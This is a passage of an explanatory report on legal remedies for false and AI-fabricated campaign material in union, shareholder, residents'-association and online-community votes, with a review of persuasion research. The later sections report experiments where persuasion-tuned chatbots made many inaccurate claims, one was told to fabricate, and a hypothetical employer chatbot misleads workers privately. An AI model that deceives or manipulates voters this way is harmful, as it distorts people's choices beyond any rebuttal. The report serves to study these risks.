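The right of reply works best when the campaign is long. UAW members had about 45 days between the first mailing of ballots and the deadline, enough time for a candidate to record a denial and send it to everyone, although some members would already have voted. The Teamsters' magazine is too slow for an urgent reply, because campaign material is due before the start of the month preceding publication. Email is much faster. An organization that relies on replies should decide in advance how quickly it will send them.

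The right is also limited to candidates. The Act doesn't require a union to distribute mailings for members who oppose a contract, or for a negotiator whose voice someone has cloned.

### Why it is hard to prove that enough voters were misled

The ballot is secret, so nobody can match the people who saw a fake with the votes they cast. Voters who learn it was fake may be embarrassed to admit that it fooled them, or may not know whether they would have voted differently without it. But supporters of the losing candidate have an incentive to say that it changed their minds.

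Investigators may not get the records they need either. After the dispute in Las Vegas, Hillman's office asked Caesars Palace for surveillance video of the escalators, and the hotel refused to hand it over without a subpoena. The office would probably have at least as much trouble getting account records from a social media company or a voice-cloning service.

Under this test, the margin matters more than the quality of the fake. Suppose 600 members of Local 63 had heard a cloned recording of a candidate. At the actual margin of 547, 274 of them, or 46%, would have had to switch their votes to change the result. With a margin of ten, six switches, or 1%, would have been enough. A complainant could plausibly find six members willing to describe what happened, but she would struggle to find 274. The test therefore protects small, closely divided unions much better than large ones with clear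 winners. That is defensible when the only question is whether to hold another election, but it is a poor reason to let a forger go unpunished, and the UAW monitor did not wait to see whether Jensen's threat had affected the count.

Much of the difficulty would disappear if impersonating a candidate were a violation in its own right. Officials could then penalize the forger without measuring the effect on voters, as they already do with threats. The Act also requires unions to follow their own constitutions when they elect officers. If a union's constitution banned impersonation, a losing candidate could argue that a breach of the ban violated the Act, and that the union had to show the breach made no difference. A court would have to decide whether such a ban was compatible with members' right to free speech and with the Labor Department's rule against regulating literature. The argument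 for the ban is fairly strong, because the Act protects a member's right to express her own views, and a member who uses a cloned voice presents her views as someone else's. It would be safest for an outside supervisor to enforce the ban after the material had gone out, because a union president who could inspect his opponents' recordings for signs of AI would regain the power that Congress took away in 1959.

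## Votes in companies, residents' associations, cooperatives and online communities

When American shareholders vote, courts still decide whether a campaign statement was false and whether it was important enough to matter, which the National Labor Relations Board stopped doing for union elections in 1982. Residents' associations and most cooperatives have no such tradition, and in many online communities nobody can be sure who the voters are.

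### What the law forbids in a shareholder campaign

A 1934 statute lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, make the rules for proxy solicitations. Its Rule 14a-9 bans any solicitation that is false or misleading about a material fact, or misleads by omitting one. As PocketLaw's *False or misleading statements* sets out, the rule applies to any "communication, written or oral", and a campaigner who sends new material must correct earlier statements that have since become false.

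The SEC staff's *Proxy Rules and Schedules 14A/14C* also defines "solicitation" broadly. It includes any message "reasonably calculated" to make shareholders give, withhold or revoke a proxy, even if the message comes from a company that isn't collecting proxies itself. A message in a cloned voice would qualify as easily as a letter, and nobody would have to argue that a recording is a kind of document, as a union might before the Board.

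The rule also gives examples of material that may mislead. According to *Lying in Corporate Elections* (2024) by Sidley, a law firm that defends companies against activist investors, these include predictions of future market value, disparaging claims without enough factual support, and hiding who is sending the material. The last example covers much the same conduct as the forgery exception, so dissident investors could violate the rule by making their letter look like the company's own.

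### When a falsehood is important enough

The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), which FindLaw reproduces. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC from its founder's family and placed five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. TSC's directors then proposed selling all of the company's assets to National for National's securities. The proxy statement disclosed the 34% stake and the five nominees but omitted that National's president chaired TSC's board.

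It also told shareholders that an investment bank considered the deal fair, partly because they would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price of their shares. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later. The warrants were trading at $5.25, but the bank had valued them at about $3.50. The appeals court calculated that the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen in anticipation of the deal, and that the premium was still 14% based on prices a month earlier.

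The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought almost anything could pass that test, and that managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote, meaning that the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. Nobody has to show that the fact would have changed a vote. Under this test, the omissions were not so obviously material that a judge could rule on them without a trial.

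The *Hollywood Ceramics* test was similar, but the Board also considered whether the other side had time to reply. The total mix standard indirectly takes some account of this, because a court may decide that a false claim no longer changed much if the company had already corrected it prominently. The standard can also make a fabrication more serious, since a fake recording of the chief executive admitting to hiding losses would alter nearly any shareholder's view of a merger.

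### False opinions

Campaigners often state opinions, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991) that an opinion, such as a director calling a price "high", can be proved false. A parent company that owned 85% of a bank wanted to buy out the remaining 2,000 or so shareholders at $42 a share. The bank's directors recommended the deal and said they had approved it because it offered a "high" value. One shareholder, Doris Sandberg, sued, alleging that the directors did not believe this and had recommended the deal to keep their seats. A jury agreed with her and found that the shares were worth $60.

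The Court reasoned that a statement of opinion makes two factual claims: that the speaker holds the opinion, and that something is true of its subject, in this case the value of the shares. Sandberg could challenge both with evidence about the bank's assets and its directors' reasons. But the Court would not impose liability for insincerity alone, so the directors' private doubts would not have been enough if $42 really had been a high price. Printing the true figures elsewhere in the document would protect directors only if the contradiction was so obvious that the false statement could no longer influence a reasonable reader.

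Someone who fabricates a recording of a director privately calling a merger price too low is making a false factual claim, that the director said those words. The forger might argue that the price really is too low, so the opinion is sound and only the speaker's belief is false, but the false claim about what was said should defeat that argument. The claim matters to shareholders because, as the Court said of directors generally, they know far more about the company than an ordinary investor could find out.

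### Stopping the vote, or undoing it

Shareholders usually don't have to prove that a lie changed enough votes, which is the hardest part of many union cases. In *Mills v. Electric Auto-Lite* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a merger that needed approval from two-thirds of Auto-Lite's shares, of which the companies behind the merger controlled about 54%. Auto-Lite's directors recommended the merger without disclosing that the other company in the deal had nominated all 11 of them. Shareholders voted about 950,000 of the 1,160,000 shares in favor, including 317,000 that minority shareholders voted by proxy.

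The merger therefore needed about 140,000 of those 317,000 votes. The Court required the complaining shareholders to show only that the omission was material and that the solicitation as a whole was an "essential link" in getting the merger approved. The solicitation was an essential link because the companies could not have reached two-thirds without soliciting the minority. A strict outcome test would have required the shareholders to show that more than half of the minority votes might have gone the other way. The justices adopted the less demanding test partly to avoid "the impracticalities of determining how many votes were affected".

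In *Virginia Bankshares*, the directors had misled shareholders, but the Court held that Sandberg could not recover the $18 a share that the jury had awarded. The parent company's 85% was enough to approve the buyout by itself, so the minority's votes were not "essential". The law still has an outcome test of a kind, but judges ask whether the campaigner needed the votes instead of counting the people who believed the lie.

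Before the meeting, a court can order corrected disclosures or forbid the company to use proxies it obtained with misleading material. Afterwards, it can set the transaction aside, order a new vote or award damages, but none of these is automatic. The Court said in *Mills* that a fair price does not excuse a misleading solicitation, though judges may consider the price when choosing a remedy. They can also be reluctant to separate companies that have already merged.

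Speed depends heavily on the complainant. In both *Mills* and *TSC*, the shareholder sued the day before the meeting and never pressed the court for an order stopping the vote. The Supreme Court decided *Mills* about seven years later and *TSC* about six and a half years later, and sent both back to the lower courts, so the Board's delays look short by comparison.

### Why courts go on judging the truth here

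The Board's majority in *Midland* assumed that voters treat campaign literature as propaganda. The Supreme Court assumed nearly the opposite about directors' statements, because the law obliges directors to act in shareholders' interests and shareholders know it. That helps explain why judges are strict with directors, but not why an activist hedge fund must obey the same rule, since everybody knows the fund is campaigning for its own slate.

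Written records probably explain more. Campaigners in a proxy fight normally file their material with the SEC under their own names, so people rarely dispute who said what. The Court in *Virginia Bankshares* also observed that directors' reasons are usually a matter of corporate record, which a complainant can check against minutes and valuations. An employer trying to rebut a leaflet about pay at unnamed warehouses has no comparable records to check it against.

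Shareholders may also be able to recover the money they spend on a lawsuit. A misled shareholder may win damages, and in *Mills* the Court made the company pay the complainants' legal costs because their suit had benefited all the shareholders. Workers who vote on a false pay table can get a second election at best. Specialized courts are a weaker explanation than people sometimes suppose. Delaware's Court of Chancery specializes in corporate disputes and hears related claims under state law, but suits under Rule 14a-9 go to ordinary federal judges. Perhaps more important, those judges have to follow the Supreme Court's precedents, whereas each new majority on the Board could overrule the last one.

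Contested votes are also rare. By 1 June 2026, only one proxy contest at a US company worth at least $250 million had gone to a vote that year, at the supermarket company Ingles Markets, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (2026). That figure excludes disputed mergers and contests that settled, but the Board still has far more elections to handle.

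The rule's survival doesn't prove that it stops people from lying. Sidley argues that many activists violate the proxy rules repeatedly and "apparently face no repercussions". The firm's clients would benefit from stricter enforcement against activists, and both sides probably exaggerate. Still, private lawsuits are expensive, and a campaigner who wins the vote may start acting on the result before a case reaches trial.

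Companies that want to leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot, sometimes because they consider its supporting statement materially false, used to ask SEC staff in advance whether they would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of these requests for the coming season of shareholder meetings. *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, followed the effects of the change. Companies now have to make more of these judgments themselves, and a shareholder who disagrees may have to sue.

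### An anonymous deepfake of a chief executive

Suppose a fake video of a company's chief executive spreads on investor forums two days before shareholders vote on a merger. In the video, the executive tells a friend that a much better offer is on the way. Nobody knows who posted it. No well-known case like this has yet involved a shareholder vote, but criminals have already fooled employees by imitating executives. The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee joined a video call with a deepfaked chief financial officer.

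The video is almost certainly an unlawful solicitation. It is false, it seems designed to make people vote no or revoke their proxies, and the prospect of a better offer is obviously material. But a court cannot make an unknown person take it down or pay damages. Although the SEC has subpoena powers that a private shareholder lacks, it is unlikely to trace the video by Friday.

The company can do quite a lot without a court. On Thursday morning it can publish and file a denial where investors know to look. Shareholders can generally revoke a proxy and vote again until the meeting, so anyone the video fooled can change their vote back. If there is too little time, the company can usually adjourn the meeting. These protections don't depend on anyone judging what is true, and they would also help in a union vote.

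A fake video that helps the company is a harder case. It might show the leading opponent of the merger admitting that he was paid to oppose it. The directors might know or suspect that the video is fake, but they didn't make it and have never mentioned it. Rule 14a-9 requires that their own statements not mislead people, but it probably doesn't require them to correct a stranger's. If the merger passes, its opponents would struggle to show that the company's solicitation was false.

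Voters may be misinformed even when nobody is campaigning. *AI as the New Proxy Advisor*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, suggests that both small investors and institutions may rely on AI to digest proxy material before they vote. A chatbot that misstates the terms of a merger misleads the voter, even though nobody meant to solicit her proxy. If the mistake came from a fake video that the chatbot found on a forum, she might never learn its source.

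### Equal access in California's associations

California's rules for residents' associations are closer to the federal rules for union officer elections. If an association lets one candidate or member campaign in its newsletter, on its website or in its other media, section 5105 of the state's Civil Code (reproduced by the legal research service Counsel Stack) requires it to give equal access to everyone else with a point of view. The association "shall not edit or redact any content", though it may add a statement that the author is responsible for it. It must also let campaigners use any common meeting space for free and appoint one or three independent inspectors to run the vote.

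*Wittenberg v. Beachwalk Homeowners* (California Court of Appeal, 2013) concerned the sort of abuse the law is meant to prevent. Beachwalk's board had removed a swimming pool and wanted to remove two more, but the association's rules required a two-thirds vote for changes to common areas costing over $1,000. The board asked members to relax that rule. It needed 227 yes votes before it could ask a court to approve the change. It got 188 in December 2010 and 219 the following April. The board told members it would keep holding ballots, at about $5,000 each, until it had enough votes. In August it got 258, with 105 against.

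Throughout, the board urged a yes vote in the newsletter and on the website, and refused to print an opponent's reply. Supporters of the change also wrote the "Case against" that went out with the ballots. The trial judge thought the board was entitled to speak for the association. The appeals court disagreed because board members are members too, and held that they must either share the association's media with opponents or stop campaigning in it. The ruling addresses the weakness of official channels that the UPS leaflet exposed, at least where the officials are willing to obey.

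Cooperatives could easily adopt the rule. California already applies it to many housing cooperatives, because its law on residential developments covers them. Food and worker cooperatives mostly depend on their own bylaws, the general statutes on cooperatives and the ordinary courts. If such a cooperative sends out arguments for and against a proposal, it should let the opponents write their own instead of asking a chatbot to do it, which would repeat Beachwalk's mistake even if the text read well.

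California law is fairly generous to members who challenge an association's election. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 5145*, they have at least a year to sue and can use small claims court in some cases. If the association broke the election rules, the judge must void the result unless the association proves that the breach didn't affect it. The judge can also impose a penalty of up to $500 for each violation.

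The California Court of Appeal's 2025 decision in *Arroyo v. Pacific Ridge* shows how that burden may work. In December 2023, a San Diego association of 607 homes voted on whether to remove a director, Rachel Arroyo. The ballot mailing included a statement from the man who hoped to replace her, but the inspector left out Arroyo's defense because she was not a candidate. Members voted 369 to 5 to remove her, with one abstention. Nearly two years later, the court ruled that the mailing counted as association media and that Arroyo should have had equal access to it. It left the trial judge to decide whether to void the vote.

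The association can make a strong argument from the numbers. If all 232 households that didn't vote had voted for Arroyo, she would still have lost by 369 to 237. With the original turnout, about half of the people who voted to remove her would have had to switch sides. But those people had received an official mailing with only one side's statement in it, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of how they would have voted after reading both.

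*Arroyo v. Pacific Ridge Expanding the Reach of "Association Media"*, by Epsten, a law firm that advises associations, suggests that associations may want to stop mailing candidates' statements. That would comply with the law, but members would then learn about candidates mainly from neighbors and group chats, where a fake is harder to spot and answer.

The ban on editing has the same drawback as the Teamsters' rule against refusing literature. If the newsletter has carried other candidates' messages, the association apparently also has to carry a candidate's link to a fake recording in which the cloned voice of his rival, the treasurer, admits to taking a bribe. The treasurer can demand equal space for a denial, which helps a lot if the next newsletter appears before the vote. If the candidate instead posts the recording anonymously in a residents' chat, section 5145 offers no remedy, because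 the association has broken no rule.

### Criminal penalties in Florida

Florida made fraudulent voting activity in homeowners' association elections a crime in 2023 and amended the statute in 2024. The Florida House of Representatives' *Fraudulent voting activities relating to association elections; penalties* shows that the original version covered false oaths, fraud in connection with a vote and interference with a member's ballot. The current text, in the Florida Senate's *Fraudulent voting activities relating to association elections; penalties* (2025), also lists threats, bribery, vote buying and knowingly helping someone commit these offenses. Each offense is a first-degree misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail.

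None of the offenses simply prohibits lying to voters. The word "deceive" appears in a clause about threats, bribery "or any other corruption" aimed at a member "when the member is voting". A prosecutor could try to apply that clause, or the broader ban on fraud in connection with a vote "to be cast", to an AI impersonation of a treasurer. The defense would answer that the legislature was thinking of ballots and bribes, and courts tend to read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor.

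The statute fits a fake notice giving the wrong voting date somewhat better, because it covers preventing a member from voting. But the clause then mentions fraudulently changing a ballot, envelope or voting certificate, and a judge might decide that it covers only those acts.

Florida has two advantages over California in dealing with fabrications. Its statute applies to any "person", including an outsider with no role in the association, and the police can get a warrant for account records, which a volunteer election committee cannot. But a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the statute doesn't provide for a new vote, so a resident who lost by three votes might see the forger fined a year later while the winner stayed in office. An association could reasonably want both California's protection of access to voters and Florida's penalties for certain kinds of cheating.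 Even together, the two laws would not clearly cover a false testimonial from an invented neighbor.

### When nobody knows who the voters are

Employers have payrolls, companies have shareholder registers and associations have lists of homes. These records make it hard for a forger to invent voters, though he can still invent statements. Many online communities identify members only by their accounts, so one person can open dozens and vote from each, which computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*. If 60 people vote 35 to 25 to keep a moderator, someone with 11 extra accounts can remove her.

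Casting those 11 votes is closer to tampering with the count than to deceiving voters. But fake supporters can also deceive people without voting. Forty fake accounts complaining about the moderator look like a revolt, and real members may join it or keep quiet. Running that many accounts used to be tedious, and people often got caught because all their accounts wrote alike. A language model can now give each account its own history, opinions and spelling mistakes.

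Some communities assign votes by token instead of by account. Tokens are digital assets that people buy or earn. Under a rule of one token, one vote, a person with 100 tokens gains no votes by spreading them over 100 accounts, but the rich can outvote everyone else. To limit this, some communities count the square root of each account's tokens, so that 100 tokens bring only 10 votes. False accounts then become useful again, because 100 accounts with one token each have 100 votes between them. A community can use such a rule safely only if it knows which accounts belong to the same person.

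Token voting can also produce doubtful supporters, as it did in an early 2020 dispute over Steem, a social network that ran on a blockchain (a shared ledger kept by many computers). AI played no known part in the dispute. Token holders elected 20 "witnesses" to run the ledger, and any 17 of them could change its software. A holder could give the full weight of her tokens to each of up to 30 witnesses, so whoever controlled the largest block of votes could fill all 20 seats.

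That February, Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. Steemit owned a large reserve of tokens that it had said it would use for development, and it had not voted with them in witness elections. The witnesses feared that Sun would, so they changed the software to freeze the reserve. Sun had reason to object, since he had just paid for those tokens.

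On 2 March three cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, used tokens their customers had deposited to help vote the witnesses out. Twenty little-known accounts replaced them, and the reserve was free again. Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said the company had thought it was approving a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes after an outcry.

The ledger recorded every vote correctly, but that did not settle three complaints about the vote. The customers' tokens had counted as support for Sun's side, although nobody had asked the customers. The new witnesses appeared to be 20 separate operators, but critics believed that Sun controlled them all. And if Zhao's account is right, one of the largest voters had misunderstood what the vote was about.

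No judge or regulator reviewed the election. Sun's opponents copied the ledger without the disputed reserve and started a separate network called Hive on 20 March. This took them 18 days, far less than a contested union election usually takes, but it split the community. Members of a residents' association don't have this option because they can't copy their building.

Communities with trusted moderators have milder options. On Wikipedia, a small group of volunteers can compare technical traces, such as internet addresses, to see whether several accounts probably belong to one person, and administrators can block them. Editors also settle many disputes by weighing arguments instead of counting votes. This used to make extra accounts much less useful, because whoever ran them had to come up with a sensible argument for each one, but AI can now write those arguments.

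### The settings compared

| Setting | Who can rule | On what standard | How fast | With what remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union representation election | A regional director, then the Board | Forgeries that hide propaganda; threats and other misconduct; false claims alone don't count | Objection due within seven days; a ruling can take months or years | New election |
| Union officer election | The Labor Department and federal courts; an outside supervisor in some unions | Equal access, no threats, no union or employer money; usually an outcome test | About three weeks to three months in the 2026 supervised cases | New election; some supervisors can also penalize campaigners |
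| Shareholder vote | Federal courts; the SEC can also sue | Materially false or misleading solicitation | Before the meeting if someone seeks an order in time; otherwise often years | Correction, injunction, new vote, damages |
| California residents' association or housing cooperative | State courts, including small claims | Equal access to association media; the association must prove that a breach made no difference | Nearly two years to the appeal ruling in *Arroyo* | Voided result; up to $500 per violation |
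| Florida homeowners' association | Criminal courts, if a prosecutor brings a case | Fraud, threats or bribery, beyond reasonable doubt | Depends on the police and prosecutor | Fine or jail; no new vote under this statute |
| Other cooperatives | Usually the cooperative's own board or election committee, then a court | Bylaws and general cooperative law | Days if the bylaws set a deadline; much longer in court | Whatever the bylaws or the court allow |
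| Online community with moderators | Moderators or administrators | The community's own rules on conduct and false accounts | Hours to weeks | Removed posts, blocked accounts, repeated vote |
| Online community that votes by token | Often nobody except the token holders | Whatever the software permits | 18 days from takeover to split in the Steem dispute | Another vote, or a separate network |

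## Do false campaign claims change votes?

Board members who wanted to judge campaign claims believed that a serious falsehood could change an election, while those who wanted to stop judging them believed that it rarely did. The disagreement is partly factual, and researchers tested some of the factual claims in real union elections while the Board was still debating.

### Interviews in 31 elections

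*Union Representation Elections*, a 1976 book by law professors Julius Getman and Stephen Goldberg and psychologist Jeanne Herman, reported on 31 elections and interviews with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether illegal campaigning, such as threatening union supporters, changed more votes than legal campaigning. They therefore chose elections in which they expected the employer to break the law, judging by such things as the reputation of its law firm. Employers committed unfair labor practices in 22 of the 31 elections.

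Interviewers asked a sample of employees how they meant to vote soon after the election was called, before the company's campaign had really begun. Right after the election, they asked the same people how they had voted and what they remembered of the campaign. The researchers also interviewed the people who had run each side's campaign, so they could compare employees' memories with what each side had told them.

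Getman, Goldberg and Herman (1972), in *The National Labor Relations Board Voting Study*, describe an early trial of the method at a discount store chain and a Chicago manufacturer. They predicted votes from employees' earlier opinions of unions and of their own jobs, and got 90 out of 110 right. Guessing that everybody would vote no would have got 65 right, so the opinions did help predict votes.

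The full study also found that most employees had decided early how to vote. The main figures appear in Goldberg, Getman and Brett (1981), a reply to critics also titled *Union Representation Elections* (Brett is Herman under a later name). At the first interview, 90% of employees had a firm intention and 6% were undecided. Of those with a firm intention, 87% voted accordingly. Employees remembered only two or three issues per campaign, and fewer than a quarter could recall with any accuracy what wages the union claimed to have won elsewhere. The misleading table in *Hollywood Ceramics* was about wages elsewhere.

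The researchers concluded that false claims were very unlikely to matter, reasoning that a leaflet can't mislead people who don't take in what it says. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a worker can forget a wage figure within days and still have the impression that union shops pay better.

They also didn't test the effect of lies directly, because they could not practicably identify the misrepresentations that the Board would have acted on. They inferred that lies would do little because threats had made no measurable difference. But threats may be easier to resist than lies. In two-thirds of the union campaigns, the union had warned employees that the company would try to persuade or frighten them, and many took a threat as proof that they needed a union. An organizer can't prepare people in the same way for a forged message whose contents she doesn't know.

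### How both sides of the Board used the study

The *Shopping Kart* majority cited the study in 1977. In their dissent, Members Fanning and Jenkins incorrectly stated that the interviewers had asked about employees' original intentions only after the election. A year later, as part of the *General Knit* majority, they argued that the study supported their position.

They thought the campaign might have influenced 19% of the voters, apparently adding the 6% who were undecided to the 13% who switched. Member Penello replied that the figure was at most 5%, the share who had been undecided or opposed and ended up voting for the union. This was the only group in which the researchers had found a link between changing sides and knowing what a campaign had said. Penello's reading is closer to what the study found, but even 5% can decide an election. In nine of the 31 elections, the winner needed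 the votes of people who had been undecided or had switched.

The *General Knit* majority also thought that one study of 31 elections in one part of the country could not outweigh the Board's 43 years of experience. Goldberg and colleagues answered that Board members don't normally run elections or hear witnesses. Penello, the only member who had worked in a regional office, had dissented.

The researchers had recommended that the Board stop regulating speech and that it let unions hold meetings on company premises whenever employers did. They found that 83% of employees attended company meetings and only 36% attended union meetings. They also complained that the Board adopted the first recommendation only for misleading statements and ignored the second. A union that can't reach most voters is badly placed to correct what the employer tells them.

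### Dickens's reanalysis

Dickens (1983), in *The Effect of Company Campaigns on Certification Elections*, reanalyzed the Getman team's data and reached a different conclusion. He used a probit model, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability that someone votes a certain way, and controlled for factors that other studies had left out. Threats and actions against union supporters had statistically significant effects on votes. So did captive-audience speeches, which employers give to employees during working hours, and some written communications. In elections he simulated with the model, these tactics could make an important difference to who won.

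Getman, Goldberg and Brett returned to the dispute in *The Relationship Between Free Choice and Labor Board Doctrine* (1984). In their 1981 reply to earlier critics, they had already argued that the Board can't justify its rules just by showing that campaigning affects votes, and must also show that the tactics it forbids affect more votes than the tactics it allows. This argument also applies to Dickens, whose results are partly consistent with it, since his list includes ordinary speeches as well as threats. But the argument is about whether to regulate, and it leaves open the possibility that a false leaflet changes votes.

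The sample may have been too small to show whether unlawful campaigning changed votes. The Getman team reported that, among employees who had meant to vote for the union, 7% voted against it where the company's campaign was lawful, 10% where the company broke the law, and 9% where its violations were serious enough to justify an order to bargain. When the unlawful campaigns are pooled, the rate is just under three percentage points higher than in lawful ones. The margin of error, by a rough calculation, is nearly four points either way, so the data are compatible with both no effect and an effect of six points.

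### A small effect in a unit of 60

An effect as small as three points can easily decide a close vote. Suppose 60 warehouse workers are voting on a union. By the Getman study's figures, about 11 of them would be undecided or would change their minds. Round that to ten, and say that each of the ten has a 50% chance of voting yes, while 26 workers are certain to vote for the union and 24 are certain to vote against it. If everybody votes, the union needs 31 votes, so it has to win at least five of the ten uncertain voters. It has a 62% chance of doing so.

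Now suppose the company hands out a false leaflet that lowers support for the union by an average of three percentage points across the unit, or 1.8 of the 60 votes. All of the change has to come from the ten open voters, so each one's chance of voting yes drops by 18 points, to 32%. The union's chance of winning falls to 19%.

| Average fall in support | Votes lost on average | Chance that each open voter votes yes | Union's chance of winning |
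|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 62% |
| 1 point | 0.6 | 44% | 47% |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 32% | 19% |

Fifty of these 60 workers never waver, so the example fits the Getman team's finding that most people decide early. If the union lost, nobody could prove that the leaflet was responsible, because the union would have lost 38% of the time without it.

The closeness of the vote matters more than the number of voters. If 36 workers had been certain to vote yes, the leaflet would not have changed the result. In SAG-AFTRA's 2023 ratification vote, three percentage points would have been about 1,650 votes, roughly a tenth of the number that had to switch to defeat the contract.

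### Field experiments in public elections

Political scientists have much more data on public elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a real campaign mails, calls or canvasses a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compare that group's choices with those of voters the campaign did not contact.

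In the last two months before a general election, the average effect of campaign contact was roughly zero. The best guess was that a campaign persuades about one in every 800 voters it contacts. An effect that small would lower the union's chance of winning at the warehouse from 62% to about 60%.

Campaigns did better on ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question directly. The average effect was 3.2 points, and one experiment with canvassing on a collective bargaining measure found 6.5. The average in primary elections was 4.5 points, but it rested on only seven estimates and the true figure could be zero. Kalla and Broockman attribute these differences to party labels, which settle most people's choice in a general election but can't guide voters in a primary or on a ballot measure. They also found that the effects of persuasion early in a general election campaign tended to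 wear off before election day.

These experiments tested ordinary campaign messages, true or false, and all predated chatbots that could argue with each voter individually. For years they were the main reason to think that campaigns rarely change minds. Two large sets of experiments published in December 2025 have since weakened the case for that view.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

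Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

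Lin and colleagues ran a similar experiment about candidates, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Support for the favored candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the change lasted a month. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people who had preferred another candidate by roughly ten points (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics (Scientific American, *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*). This fits Kalla and Broockman's pattern, in which people are easier to persuade when they have no party label to follow.

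A shift in points does not necessarily change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale still disagrees, and Science News notes that the American chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did find people switching sides on policies. It compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues for about eight hours. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, so it seems to win largely by supplying more information.

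Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word AI-written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. If Argyle's team is right, an AI-written leaflet may do about as well as a chatbot.

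### Persuasion and accuracy

The settings that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 British experiments, when researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. With the most persuasive combinations of settings, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

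The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, who worked on both sets of experiments, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." According to Rand, a model that has to supply many facts runs out of good ones and starts using bad ones.

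The researchers also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Lying can still do harm. If a false claim persuades about as well as a true one, a campaign that the facts don't favor can make up for it by inventing claims. For example, an employer that pays $6 below the local union rate has no good true answer to a leaflet about the gap, but it could use a chatbot to write twenty plausible false ones.

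A chatbot's false claims would also be unusually hard to rebut, because it would make them in private conversations that the union never sees. Suppose the company gives its 60 warehouse workers a chatbot to answer questions about the union. If it performed like the most persuasive combinations in the British experiments, it would make nearly 400 false statements by the end of the campaign.

### Which internal votes are most exposed

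Representation elections are probably the most resistant to false claims. Workers' general opinion of unions guides their vote much as a party label does in a general election, which may be why the Getman team could predict so many votes from that opinion. Workers also know their own pay, their managers and one another. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller but still substantial among people who knew the issue well (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less).

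A contract ratification vote is more like a ballot measure. Nearly everyone voting is already in the union, so a member's opinion of unions does little to help her decide whether to accept this particular contract. The new contract may be hundreds of pages long, and she may have only a few weeks to read it. She knows her job well but may know nothing about how a new pension formula works. Shareholders voting on a merger and cooperative members voting on a complicated rule change face the same difficulty. Officer elections are more like primaries, because the candidates usually come from the same union, but the evidence on primaries is too uncertain to support much of a conclusion.

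Short campaigns also leave less time for persuasion to wear off. More than half of a chatbot's effect on opinion may disappear within a month, but members who hear a false claim the night before a vote will cast their ballots before much of the effect has faded.

Knowing the source gives voters some protection, as the *Midland* majority assumed. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it was less persuasive if they perceived it as politically biased. But the participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, and many still moved toward the candidate it supported.

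All the AI experiments probably overstate how persuasive a chatbot would be in a workplace. The participants had signed up for a study and gave the chatbot several minutes of attention, without interruption from the other side. A warehouse worker might close the chat after one message or ask a colleague whether the message was true. However, the chatbots never pretended to be somebody the participants knew. A cloned message from a chief negotiator could persuade people in a few seconds without offering any argument, and these experiments do not estimate how many votes it would change.

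### A study that would settle it

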